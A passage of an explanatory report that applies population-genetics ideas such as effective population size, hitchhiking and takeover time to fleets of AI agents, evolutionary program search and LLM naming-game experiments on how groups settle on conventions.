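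In principle, the operator of a fleet of agents could measure Ne in a similar way, by adding a harmless comment to half of the system prompts and tracking the share of prompts that contain it. That share would typically change by half a percentage point per generation if Ne were 10,000, and by 16 points if Ne were ten.

### Who can copy whom

In 2005 Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak founded *evolutionary graph theory*, which studies populations whose members can replace only some of the others. Each agent occupies a point in a network, and the links show where its copies can go. A network is an *amplifier* of selection if a single fitter newcomer has a better chance of taking over (a higher fixation probability) than in a well-mixed population, and a *suppressor* if its chance is worse. Many networks are neither. According to *Amplifiers and Suppressors of Selection for the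 Moran Process on Undirected Graphs* (2016), the fixation probability is exactly that of the Moran model if every agent has the same number of neighbours.

The best-known amplifier is the star, in which one hub is linked to all the other agents (the "leaves") and the leaves are linked only to the hub. At each step, one agent makes a copy, with fitter agents more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a random neighbour. In a large star, a newcomer of relative fitness r takes over with a probability of about 1 − 1/r², compared with 1 − 1/r in a mixed population. A 10% advantage therefore gives it a 17% chance of taking over instead of 9%. *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised* (2013) describes a newcomer of fitness r on a star as doing about as well as one of fitness r² in a mixed population. Fitness is squared because a variant can spread from leaf to leaf only through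 the hub, and being fitter helps at both stages. A leaf must first place a copy on the hub, and the hub must then copy itself before another leaf overwrites it.

If copies can go from the hub to the leaves but never back, the network is called a burst, and it suppresses selection completely. A newcomer takes over only if it appears at the hub, which has a 1/N chance of happening however fit the newcomer is.

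Even the ordinary star stops being an amplifier if the order of events changes so that an agent first disappears at random and its neighbours then compete to fill the gap. When a leaf disappears, only the hub can fill its place, so fitness makes no difference. Fitness matters only when the hub disappears, which happens once in N steps. In the meantime, the agent at the hub overwrites about half of the leaves on average, so copying is severely skewed.

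Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, built a model that includes both orders of events as special cases and varied the rate at which individuals die spontaneously. They showed that a large star suppresses selection for fitter newcomers once this rate exceeds 1/√N. For 10,000 agents, the threshold is 0.01 if an ordinary agent's copying rate is 1. A star-shaped network of AI agents would therefore amplify selection only if agents almost never shut down unless a new copy displaced them.

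Deffner and colleagues simulated learning in more realistic networks. In random networks, Ne equaled N at every density. Networks with a few highly connected hubs lowered Ne because the people at the hubs taught many others. In "small-world" networks, where people learn mostly within tight local clusters, influence was more even and Ne rose above N.

### Traits that travel together

Copying an agent passes on together all the instructions in its system prompt and all the habits stored in its model's weights. Biologists call traits inherited this way *linked*.

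One result is *hitchhiking*, in which a trait spreads because it is inherited along with a beneficial one, as the polite greeting was with arithmetic checking. Suppose 30% of a Wright-Fisher population of 10,000 agents use this neutral greeting, and one agent acquires an instruction that gives it a 10% advantage. If the instruction takes over, every agent will descend from that one and will use the greeting only if it did. The greeting then has a 30% chance of spreading to everyone and a 70% chance of disappearing. Ordinary drift would give the same odds but take about 12,000 generations instead of about 160. The effect on the greeting is as if the population had shrunk to a single agent. A harmful trait can spread in this way too. If the greeting reduced fitness by 2%, an agent with both traits would still be about 8% fitter than one with neither.

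Selection can reduce effective population size (Ne) even in large populations. *Selection dramatically reduces effective population size in HIV-1 infection* reports simulations of ten million viruses in which selection at one site in the genome sharply lowered Ne at a linked neutral site. A trait can also hitchhike on a lineage that grows by chance. In the neutral control that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, any phrase that survived the rewriting in the largest lineage would have spread with that lineage.

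The other result, *clonal interference*, occurs when several improvements arise in separate lineages and hinder each other's spread. Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski worked out the theory for asexual organisms in 1998. Consider a Wright-Fisher population of 100,000 agents in which one copy in a million has an improvement worth 1%. One appears every ten generations, and about one in fifty survives its early risks, so a new improvement should become established every 500 generations. But an improvement needs about 1,640 generations to take over the population. Before the first has finished spreading, roughly three more will have become established, some of them in agents that lack the first. Those lineages then compete, and all but one of the improvements will be lost unless one lineage acquires the others' improvements.

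In a population of 1,000, a successful improvement would appear only once in 50,000 generations and take over in 700, so two would seldom spread at the same time. In a larger population, improvements overlap more often, and a better prompt has to beat the other improved prompts as well as the old one. The winner is the lineage whose instructions work best in total, which may not include the best single instruction. A larger population therefore gains less from selection than Ns implies.

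Okada and Hallatschek add that rapid adaptation produces jackpots even if no individual has many offspring, because most members of later generations descend from the few fittest individuals. The spread of a neutral trait in a fast-improving population therefore depends on the kind of skewed luck described above.

Sexual reproduction weakens linkage by mixing the genes of two parents. Developers can do something similar by pasting a useful instruction from one prompt into another without the greeting that accompanied it. Linkage should therefore matter most where agents are copied whole, without edits.

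### Choosing what to count

All these calculations depend on what we count as one individual. *Pacific Salmon and the Coalescent Effective Population Size* describes a population in which females lay 200,000 eggs in a season, but 190,000 of the offspring never reach the first age class. Excluding those offspring and adding up the age classes gives an N of 12,952. The paper notes that any other definition would work, as long as it is consistent. In particular, N, V and the generation length must all refer to the same unit.

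Applying this to commercial software is an inference from the theory, not a measured result. Suppose a vendor runs a million copies of an agent and updates them all at once from a single master copy. If each running copy counts as an individual, N is a million. At each update one individual supplies all million successors and the others supply none, so V is N − 1 and Ne is 1. Deffner and colleagues also get an Ne of 1 for a population in which everyone learns from one person per generation. If only master copies count, N is already 1. Either way, the million copies are not a million independent units of replacement. This is a burst network, in which an improvement to one running copy does not spread unless it reaches the master.

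With several vendors, the chance that two random copies come from the same vendor is the sum of the squared market shares. For shares of 50%, 30% and 20% this is 38%, so the effective number of vendors is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, however many copies are running.

Even when Ne is small, vendors can choose versions on good evidence, because having a million copies makes it easy to test a change before adopting it. Telling a 50.5% success rate from a 50% one takes roughly 160,000 tasks per version, if the vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The running copies can supply that data, but the vendor still makes a single decision for all of them. If the test measures the wrong thing, or the vendor changes the agent for an unrelated commercial reason, all million copies change together, and no copies of the old version are left to compete with the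 new one.

The same machines can also host populations of very different sizes. Deffner and colleagues stress that each trait has its own Ne, which depends on how that trait passes between individuals. If a million users write their own system prompts and borrow from one another, the prompts may have an Ne in the hundreds of thousands, provided that the users don't all borrow from the same few people. The model weights running those prompts may come from three vendors. A prompt with a 1% advantage could then spread predictably once a few hundred users had it, but whether a model with the same advantage spread would depend on a handful of decisions.

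## Experiments with self-replicating programs and evolutionary search

Researchers who evolve computer programs can start a hundred identical populations, start another hundred with one condition changed, and compare the results. A software vendor can't rerun the history of its agents this way to see whether the same version would win again. Experiments need repeating because luck often decides a single contest. In the Moran version of the ten-agent example, where the better prompt wins 62% of the time, researchers would need about 140 repetitions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level.

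### How Avida works

Avida is a research platform in which small computer programs evolve. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. When a program runs, it reserves memory for an offspring, copies its own instructions into that memory and splits the copy off. Copying introduces errors at a rate the experimenter sets, and some errors change how fast the offspring can copy itself.

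A population occupies a fixed number of cells, N, with at most one program in each. In the experiments described here, a new program takes an empty cell if there is one. Otherwise it overwrites the program in a randomly chosen cell, however fit that program is. This random removal causes drift, as it does in the Moran model.

Selection in Avida acts through processor time. Programs with a higher "merit" get more of it, and a program raises its offspring's merit by performing logical operations on numbers that Avida supplies. In the version used in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016), the simplest operation doubles merit and the hardest multiplies it by 32. A program's fitness is roughly its merit divided by the time it needs to copy itself. Researchers don't set the selection coefficient s in advance, so they have to run a program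 to find out how fit it is.

### Two routes to complexity

LaBar and Adami ran 100 populations at each of several sizes from 10 to 10,000, for 250,000 generations. Every population began full of copies of a 15-instruction program that could replicate but perform no logical operations. Extinction occurred in 47 of the populations with 10 members and one of those with 20. All populations with 30 or more members survived.

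Among the populations that survived, the smallest and the largest both evolved long programs. The median length was 35 instructions in populations of 10 and 36 in populations of 10,000, while populations of about 50 had the shortest programs. The populations of 10 also evolved the ability to perform the most operations, with a median of four. The median was one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, and zero at every size between 10 and 1,000.

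Avida records every ancestor of the final programs, so LaBar and Adami could trace how the programs had grown. In populations of fewer than a hundred, many of the inserted instructions that became fixed were slightly harmful when they first appeared. Later mutations could make the extra instructions useful. The largest populations usually fixed only beneficial insertions, which are rare but appear more often when more programs can mutate.

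The Moran formula explains why harmful insertions quickly become less likely to take over as the population size N grows. An insertion that reduces fitness by 20% has about a 3% chance of taking over a population of ten, compared with 10% for a neutral one. In a population of fifty, its chance is about four in a million.

Longer programs have more copying errors in total, which might itself have sped up evolution. To test this possibility, LaBar and Adami ran ten-member populations with a fixed number of errors per program. These populations evolved the ability to perform a median of two operations, still more than populations of any other size. None died out, which also addresses the possible objection that the main result excluded the 47 extinct populations and so compared only survivors at the smallest size.

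In another experiment, deletions were nine times as common as insertions. The small populations then lost their advantage, and only the largest evolved a median of more than zero operations. Drift had let the small populations keep slightly harmful changes, but whether those changes made programs longer depended on the ratio of insertions to deletions.

Because the populations differed only in the condition under test, these comparisons establish that population size and mutation bias caused the differences. The population size at which the same effects would appear in other systems remains unknown. About 80% of insertions into Avida's short starting programs are lethal, and the rest reduce fitness by 10% to 90%. LaBar and Adami therefore think the very small population size at which drift helped is specific to Avida. They expect the effect in much larger populations of *E. coli*, where insertions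 reduce fitness by 1% to 3%. To find the corresponding size for a fleet of AI agents, an operator would have to measure how much typical prompt changes reduce the agents' fitness.

### Extinction and bottlenecks

The extinctions and the gains in complexity had similar causes. A later study by LaBar and Adami, *Genome Size and the Extinction of Small Populations*, compared populations whose programs could grow with populations whose programs had a fixed length. At the lower of two mutation rates, the populations whose programs could grow died out more often. Longer programs produced more offspring that could not reproduce but still occupied cells, which lowered the effective population size. At the higher mutation rate, the ability to grow made no significant difference to extinction.

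The number of species can recover after a brief population collapse. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) studied Avida populations that contained several species and reduced some of them to as little as a single program. In the long run, these populations had the same average number of species as they would have had without the bottleneck, and they used the same resources, but the particular species kept changing. Someone who knew the resources could have predicted roughly how many species there would be, but not which lineages they would come from.

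### Programs that withstand drift

Small populations tend to lose small improvements, which is the drift barrier described earlier. LaBar and Adami asked whether such populations evolve programs that are less vulnerable to this loss in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017). They ran a hundred populations of 100 programs and a hundred of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, then took the most common program from each. Median fitness was 2.05 times the ancestor's in the large populations and 1.85 times in the small ones.

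They then put each of these programs into ten new populations of only fifty and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. Programs from the large populations lost a median of 6% of their fitness, compared with 1% for those from the small populations.

The programs differed in how mutations affected them. In the median program from a large population, 31% of possible single-instruction changes reduced fitness by less than 5%, compared with 11% in a small population's program, where more of the changes caused severe damage. As in the nearly neutral theory, only slightly harmful changes are likely to spread by drift. A system prompt comparable to the small-population programs might have a few instructions that the agent obviously can't work without, while a more fragile prompt would depend on dozens of refinements that each improve performance by half a percent.

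The difference in mutations persisted when LaBar and Adami compared ancestors of equal fitness from the two groups, so it did not arise just because the small populations had gained less fitness and had less to lose. When they prevented harmful mutations, small populations reached the same median fitness as the large ones, 2.05, and their programs were also fragile, losing 5% in the later test. Small populations therefore evolved robustness because they could not keep the fragile alternatives.

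They also worked out when this should happen in a simple model with two possible end points, a fragile one and a robust one whose fitness is lower by ε. Populations favour the robust one below a size of about

1 + ln(1/κ)/(2ε),

where κ is the chance that a mutation is beneficial divided by the average size of the benefit. With κ = 0.01 and a robust design that is 1% worse, the critical size is about 230. The formula assumes that the fragile design takes two small improvements to reach and the robust one a single large one. If the fragile design needs more steps, the critical size rises.

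### When the designer sets the selection

Evolutionary search, also called evolutionary computation, uses copying and selection to find good solutions to a problem. The designer scores each candidate and decides how scores translate into copies. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes the standard method, *tournament selection*, which draws t candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. *Truncation selection* instead ranks all the candidates and keeps a fixed number from the top.

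Suppose a firm fills each new generation of N agents by holding N tournaments with two agents in each. A single best agent enters two tournaments on average and wins every one it enters, so it leaves two copies on average where an ordinary agent leaves about one. Its selection coefficient is therefore 1, a hundred times the 1% advantage used in earlier examples. The size of its lead doesn't matter, so an agent that solves one more task than its rivals leaves as many copies on average as one that solves fifty more. Luck still matters at the start, because there is a 14% chance that no tournament includes the best agent.

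*Takeover time* is how long copies of the best variant take to fill the population. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated it for several selection methods by following average shares and ignoring chance. With two-agent tournaments, a new agent lacks the best variant only if both contestants lack it, so the share of agents without it is squared every generation. Takeover then needs about log₂N + log₂(ln N) generations. For 1,000 agents this is about 13, compared with 700 for a new variant with a steady 1% advantage.

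Truncation selection can be even faster. If the best μ of λ candidates become the parents of the next λ, the best candidate's copies multiply by λ/μ each generation. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* give the takeover time as ln λ / ln(λ/μ), which is two generations if the designer keeps 10 candidates out of 100.

The slowest method that Goldberg and Deb studied copies agents in proportion to their scores. If the scores of 1,000 agents are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives about 6,900 generations for copies of the best agent to take over the population. As the weaker agents disappear, the best agent competes with others that score only 0.1% lower, so its advantage s falls to about 0.001 and Ns to about 1. Drift alone would usually fill a population of 1,000 with copies of a single agent in fewer than 6,900 generations, so in practice chance would play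 a large part in deciding which of the top few won.

Takeover is also uncertain if the method can lose its best candidate. Rudolph's *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* proves exact results for methods that replace one candidate at a time. If the better of two random candidates overwrites the worse one, a single best candidate always takes over, after about N ln N replacements. If a copy of the better one overwrites a random member of the population instead, the best candidate takes over with probability (N + 1)/(2N). Under this second rule, nearly half of runs in a large population lose the best candidate, even though every comparison is correct.

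### Drift in evolutionary search

Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, proved how fast drift acts under truncation selection in an algorithm that stores only the probability of a 1 at each position of a bit string. Each generation, the algorithm draws λ candidate strings from these probabilities, selects the best μ, and replaces each probability with the share of 1s at that position among those μ.

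If one bit has no effect on the score, its frequency among the selected candidates is the average of μ random draws, exactly as in a Wright-Fisher population of size μ. Doerr and Zheng proved that the expected time until every candidate has the same value for this bit is proportional to μ and does not depend on λ, the number of candidates drawn. An operator who keeps the best ten of 10,000 prompts each round selects strongly, but neutral features drift as much as they did in the firm that picked its ten at random.

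The designer can weaken drift by moving each probability only a fraction ρ of the way to its new value. The time to fixation is then proportional to μ/ρ², so halving ρ makes neutral drift four times slower. Selection takes only about twice as long to produce the same change, so a smaller ρ strengthens selection relative to drift but slows the search.

*First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues, 2015) examines how strong selection must be to find a good solution and keep it. The test problem is an easy one with n yes-or-no choices, where each correct choice raises fitness by the same amount, β. New variants are rare, and each either takes over the population or disappears, with probabilities given by Kimura's formula.

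When only one choice is still wrong, one possible change improves the solution and n − 1 make it worse. The search can progress only if the improvement is roughly n times as likely to take over as each harmful change. This ratio is about e^(2Nβ), so 2Nβ has to exceed ln n. Paixão and colleagues proved that the search is fast if Nβ is at least ½ ln(11n), which is 3.5 for a hundred choices. If Nβ is a constant factor below ½ ln n, the search takes exponentially long.

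Nβ here corresponds to Ns in earlier sections. An Ns of 1 is therefore enough for selection to influence which variant wins, but not enough to perfect a prompt with a hundred features that can each go wrong. The required value rises slowly with the number of choices, reaching about 8 for a million.

### Noisy scores weaken selection

These proofs assume that the algorithm knows which candidate is better. With AI agents, it usually has to estimate this from a limited number of tasks. Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks in the long run and another solves 62%. If each attempts 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a mean of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of about 6.9. The better agent scores higher only about 61% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard deviation falls to 0.69 points and the ranking is correct about 99.8% of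 the time.

Rudolph's analysis shows how this accuracy determines the chance that a single better agent takes over the population. If a tournament picks the wrong winner with probability a, that chance exactly equals the chance that a single newcomer with relative fitness r = (1 − a)/a takes over in the Moran model. The table applies this result to one 62% agent that joins a large population of 60% agents, assuming that every tournament tests both contestants afresh.

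| Tasks per agent in each tournament | Correct rankings | Equivalent relative fitness r | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 4.6 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | over 500 | 99.8% |

The tournament always removes one agent and copies another, however noisy the scores are. Noisier scores make the choice more random, so more of the resulting change is drift. If the scores carried no information, a would be 1/2, r would be 1, and the tournament would be a neutral control.

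Repeated testing can offset much of the noise. If a population starts with five agents of each variant and each tournament uses only 100 tasks, the better variant still takes over about 91% of the time, because errors in separate tests tend to cancel out. This stops working if the firm tests each agent once and lets its copies inherit the score, because one lucky result then counts in every later tournament.

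Picking the top scorer from a large group makes the problem worse. If twenty agents each have a long-run success rate of 60% and attempt 100 tasks, the best score will average about 69%. A firm that copied the top scorer would seem to have found an agent nine points better than the rest, but it would have chosen one of twenty equals at random. Retesting the winner on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

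### Search with language models

Many recent search systems use a language model to rewrite candidate programs, then score the results and keep the better ones. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) reports that research on these systems has largely measured solution quality. Selection makes it hard to tell whether programs become alike because of their scores or because of the model's own tendencies. The paper's experiment removed selection to isolate those tendencies, but it followed single chains of rewrites with no competing lineages, so it did not measure takeover time or drift between competitors.

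Designers of these systems adjust settings that affect both selection and drift. *TurboEvolve* (2026), for example, varies how many candidates the model produces per call and divides the population into partly separate "islands". It varies the number of candidates mainly to make good use of a limited budget, since each one costs money to generate and score.

*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes two measures of drift in genetic algorithms, including the "noise takeover time". Applying the same idea to a language-model system would require a record of which program came from which. Researchers could count the replacements until every surviving program descended from one ancestor, then repeat the run with the scores shuffled at random. If takeover were about as fast with shuffled scores, its speed in the original run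 would not be evidence that the winning lineage was better.

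## How groups of language-model agents settle on a shared name

In the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995, a name takes over as agents switch to it, whereas a program in the experiments above took over by overwriting its rivals.

### Agreement without a common plan

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the game. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but didn't mention a wider group, so the agent had a reason to match its partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

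The groups still agreed. With three of the four models, one letter had become dominant by round 15. Each agent played one or two games per round on average. Groups of 200 took about as many rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, although each would have won about a tenth of the time if they were interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. Individual preference explained part of the imbalance. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups. But the imbalance also appeared where Ashery and colleagues found no individual preference. In a version with only Q and M, they asked a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory for its first choice 10,000 times. It chose M 50.8% of the time, which is within the range of chance, yet groups favoured M.

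The preference emerged as agents gained experience. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched, so the two letters were still about even in the second game. In the third game, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents now chose M 56% of the time. Agents then met M more often, which gave them more reason to use it.

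Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that such groups discover anything. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it. The models may therefore be reproducing what they have read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents still have to adapt to the names they encounter, and that recognising a game does not explain the dynamics of a whole group.

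Both points can be true, because knowing the game could explain why agents converge but not why they converge on M rather than Q. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code narrowed an agent's options after a match, which would make agreement partly automatic. Most of the later studies described below avoid this problem by leaving every name available at every step.

### How sampling breaks a tie

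Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses a simple three-step model to explain why a group agrees on a name even when no name is better than another and no agent has a preference.

First, every agent has a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each name. With two names, A and B, an undecided agent has a belief of 50% A and 50% B. Second, a randomly chosen speaker draws one name from its belief and says it to a randomly chosen listener. Third, the listener moves its belief part of the way towards what it heard. If x is the listener's old probability for A, and y is 1 when the message was A and 0 when it was B, the new probability is

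x′ = (1 − a)x + ay.

The adaptation rate, a, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far one message moves the listener. The speaker's belief stays the same.

Suppose ten agents each have a 50% probability of saying A, and a is 0.2. If the first speaker says A, the listener's probability of saying A rises to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. The group average rises to 51%, so the next speaker is slightly more likely to say A. If the first speaker says B instead, the average falls to 49%. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average has no tendency to rise or fall, but it can't stay at 50%.

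A tie between names A and B breaks because an undecided speaker still has to choose one name, and the listener treats that choice as evidence. If agents could send their whole belief instead, the listener would receive "50% A, 50% B", which matches what it already believes, and nothing would change.

Tanaka measures progress towards agreement by squaring each name's average probability and adding up the squares. This sum, U, is 1/K when K names are level and 1 when everyone is certain of the same name. Starting from a tie, the expected rise in U from a single message is

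(a²/N²) × (1 − 1/K).

In the example, the expected rise is 0.0002, the difference between 0.51² + 0.49² and 0.5. If the speaker draws m names from its belief and sends them all, the random variation partly averages out and the expected rise is m times smaller.

When a is 1, the listener adopts the name it hears, and once every agent has listened at least once, the process is the Moran model without fitness differences. Each name's chance of winning then equals its average starting probability. Tanaka calls the general process "memetic drift".

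### When a small bias decides the winner

To add selection, Tanaka gives speakers a slight bias, h, towards one name. The bias multiplies the odds of saying that name by e^h. An undecided speaker with h = 0.01 says the favoured name 50.25% of the time. Treating the group average as changing continuously, as Kimura did, gives the favoured name's chance of winning from an even start:

1/(1 + e^(−G)), where G = mNh/a.

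This is Kimura's formula with h as the selection coefficient and mN/a as the effective population size, so G does the work of Ns. The effective size is larger than N when a is small because an agent that moves only a fifth of the way each time averages over several messages, and their luck partly cancels out. For m = 1, a = 0.2 and h = 0.01, the results are:

| Agents (N) | G | Favoured name wins |
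|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |

As groups get larger, the main influence on which name wins shifts from luck to bias. The shift comes where G is about 1, at a group size of a/(m|h|), which is 20 here and would be 5 if speakers sent four names at a time. Faster adaptation raises this size because each lucky message has more effect.

The formula is least accurate when a is large, because it assumes that all agents have similar beliefs. At a = 1, every agent soon becomes certain of one name. A slight tilt then can't change what the agent says, but the formula still predicts an advantage. At a = 0.2 the error is modest. Allowing for differences between agents multiplies G by 1 − a, which lowers the three percentages to about 58%, 69% and 98%.

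A group may seem to have a bias that its individual agents lack because the individual bias is too small for the experiment to detect. Detecting a preference of 50.25% in a single agent, with an 80% chance of success at the usual significance level, would take about 300,000 answers. With 10,000 answers, an experimenter can reliably detect only preferences of about 51.4% or more. Yet under Tanaka's formula with a = 0.2, a preference of 50.8% would be enough for the favoured name to win 98% of the time in a group of 24.

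Llama's 50.8% for M may therefore have been a real preference that the test was too weak to confirm. It probably wasn't the main cause, since those agents shifted much more after a single game than a = 0.2 implies. Their lopsided responses to mixed histories are a more direct explanation. Still, finding no detectable bias in one agent is weak evidence that a large group will choose at random.

### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

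Tanaka tested the model on groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The names were three meaningless five-letter strings, and the prompt offered no reward and didn't mention agreement as a goal. Each agent saw the last ten names it had heard and answered with one of the three. Tanaka used nine group sizes from 2 to 32, with five runs of 30N interactions for each group size N and each language model.

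In both models, the early rise in *U* shrank roughly as 1/*N*² with group size *N*, and the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as *N*², as the theory predicts. For each model, a single fitted value of *a* described the curves for all group sizes reasonably well. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, increasing the number of names per message, *m*, slowed the early rise in proportion to 1/*m*, as predicted.

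Five runs are enough to show such trends but not to estimate a name's chance of winning. Even if two names were equally likely to win, one or the other would win all five runs about 6% of the time. The time measurements also left out runs in which the agents hadn't agreed by the end, which probably makes the larger groups look faster than they were. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic experiment with 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and again different names won different runs.

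In a further experiment on the change from luck to bias, GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat" as the name for an arbitrary object. The winner varied from run to run with eight agents, but Cat won consistently with 800. The formula predicts this pattern for a slight preference, although other kinds of bias would produce it too.

### Simulating larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how group size affects which word wins. They used the same payoffs as Ashery and colleagues, with two words to choose from and a memory of five games. Running thousands of live agents repeatedly would have cost too much, so they extracted each model's behaviour once and then simulated it.

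This works because an agent's prompt depends only on its memory. With two words and up to five remembered games, there are 1,365 possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues tabulated the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words. A simulated agent looks up its memory in this table and draws a word with those probabilities. In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table for Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers per memory, using a memory of three games. The table and the live answers differed significantly for only 4 of 64 memories, when chance alone would produce about three. Simulated and live groups also chose the same words at similar rates.

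The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". Flint and colleagues call the word that groups favour in each pair the strong word. Larger groups were more likely to settle on it, and large enough groups chose it in every run that reached agreement. The size needed for this ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White".

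Tanaka's formula can be compared with exact figures for GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African". The third column below is calculated with G proportional to N, as it is with a fixed bias, and scaled to match the result for ten agents.

| Agents | "African" won | Fixed bias | Early luck, then majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 96.7% |
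| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed-bias formula predicts the right direction but overestimates how fast certainty grows. In groups of 100, "White" still won about one run in 50, while the formula predicts one in 13,000.

The last column comes from a different rough calculation, also matched to the result for ten agents. It assumes that chance moves the shares early on, and that once a word's share passes a threshold, that word wins because agents follow the majority. The effect of early chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so certainty grows with the square root of N instead of with N. This calculation fits better, though four group sizes for one pair of words can't establish such a law. It also agrees with what Flint and colleagues saw in the simulations, where the word that got ahead early in a small group usually won within a few rounds.

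The dividing line also limits the forecast to groups that start with empty memories. Flint and colleagues found that, in the limit of a very large group, both words in many pairs are stable once everyone uses them. The strong word wins because groups without a history start on its side of the line. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that whether a convention could have turned out otherwise can depend on the number of agents. The weaker word might have won in a small group but never in a large one starting from the same conditions, even where it could have lasted once established.

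Groups don't always agree on a name. Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", kept using both words for as long as the simulations ran.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group's choice can differ from its members' first choices. In *amplification*, agents slightly prefer a word and the group chooses it much more reliably, as when Llama agents chose between "American" and "Mexican". In *induction*, agents with no initial preference develop one as a group, as GPT-4o agents did with "White" and "African". In *reversal*, the group usually settles on the word its members initially disfavoured. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

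A fixed selection coefficient, h, can only amplify the bias of individuals. If h is positive, the favoured name wins more than half the time at every group size, and more often in larger groups, while both names win equally often at any size if h is zero. No value of h can produce a biased group from neutral individuals or make the favoured name change as the group grows. Flint and colleagues found the same limitation in the classical naming game when they gave its agents a fixed bias.

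For induction and reversal, the bias has to depend on what an agent remembers. Suppose agents with empty memories choose A 55% of the time, but agents that have seen both names choose B 60% of the time. In a group of three, a few early matches can settle the name before the initial lean towards A fades. In a larger group, agents keep meeting partners with different habits, so they hold mixed memories for longer and their preference for B has more time to affect the outcome. An experimenter who tested only agents with empty memories would wrongly predict that A wins, and would be more confident in that prediction for larger groups.

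In population genetics, this is called frequency-dependent selection, because the agents' memories reflect how common each name has been. The direction of selection also depends on the model. For "her" and "his", the four models' first choices were almost identical, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

### What agreement is evidence of

Tanaka argues that agreement among several agents doesn't by itself show that they weighed the evidence, since groups also agree when there is no evidence to weigh. People often treat agreement as a sign that they did.

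Repeating the experiment only partly reveals why a group settled on an option. If a second group of fresh agents picks a different option, luck probably played a large part in the first result. But if twenty groups all pick the same one, a shared bias could still be the cause. Larger groups give more repeatable answers, but not necessarily better ones. For example, every simulated group of 1,000 GPT-4o agents settled on "African", in a game where either word would have earned the same points.

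If the agents are choosing between budget plans called X and Y, a user could test whether the names affect the choice by swapping them and running a new group. A group that is responding to the plans will now favour the other name, while a group that merely prefers the name X will pick X again. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the conference version of Tanaka's work, uses a municipal budget prompt of this kind, with neutral codes for the plans. It proposes the drift model as a baseline for judging whether a group has combined evidence or amplified chance.

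It also helps to record each agent's answer before the discussion. If most agents privately preferred one option but the group settled on another, something changed the outcome in between, though not necessarily an argument. The reversals in Llama groups occurred even though the agents exchanged only single words and gave no reasons.

These results don't rule out that groups of models can reason together, because the naming game deliberately leaves out evidence and correct answers. Minegishi and colleagues cite experiments in which debate between copies of a model made their answers more accurate, and that improvement is evidence that the copies reasoned together.

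### How long agreement takes

Tanaka and Flint disagree about how the time to agreement grows with group size. In Tanaka's model, it grows as N² interactions, or N rounds of N interactions each. Each message moves the group average by about a/N in a random direction. A random walk needs the square of the number of steps a direct route would take, so going from a tie to agreement takes roughly (N/a)² messages. The Moran model gives the same result, since neutral takeovers last about N generations.

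Flint and colleagues found that the most common agreement time, measured in rounds, grew only with the logarithm of the group size N, then levelled off in the largest groups. Majority-following produces this pattern because a name's lead grows in proportion to its size and soon becomes decisive. A larger group takes longer only because its first chance lead is a smaller share of the group.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

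| | Tanaka | Flint and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
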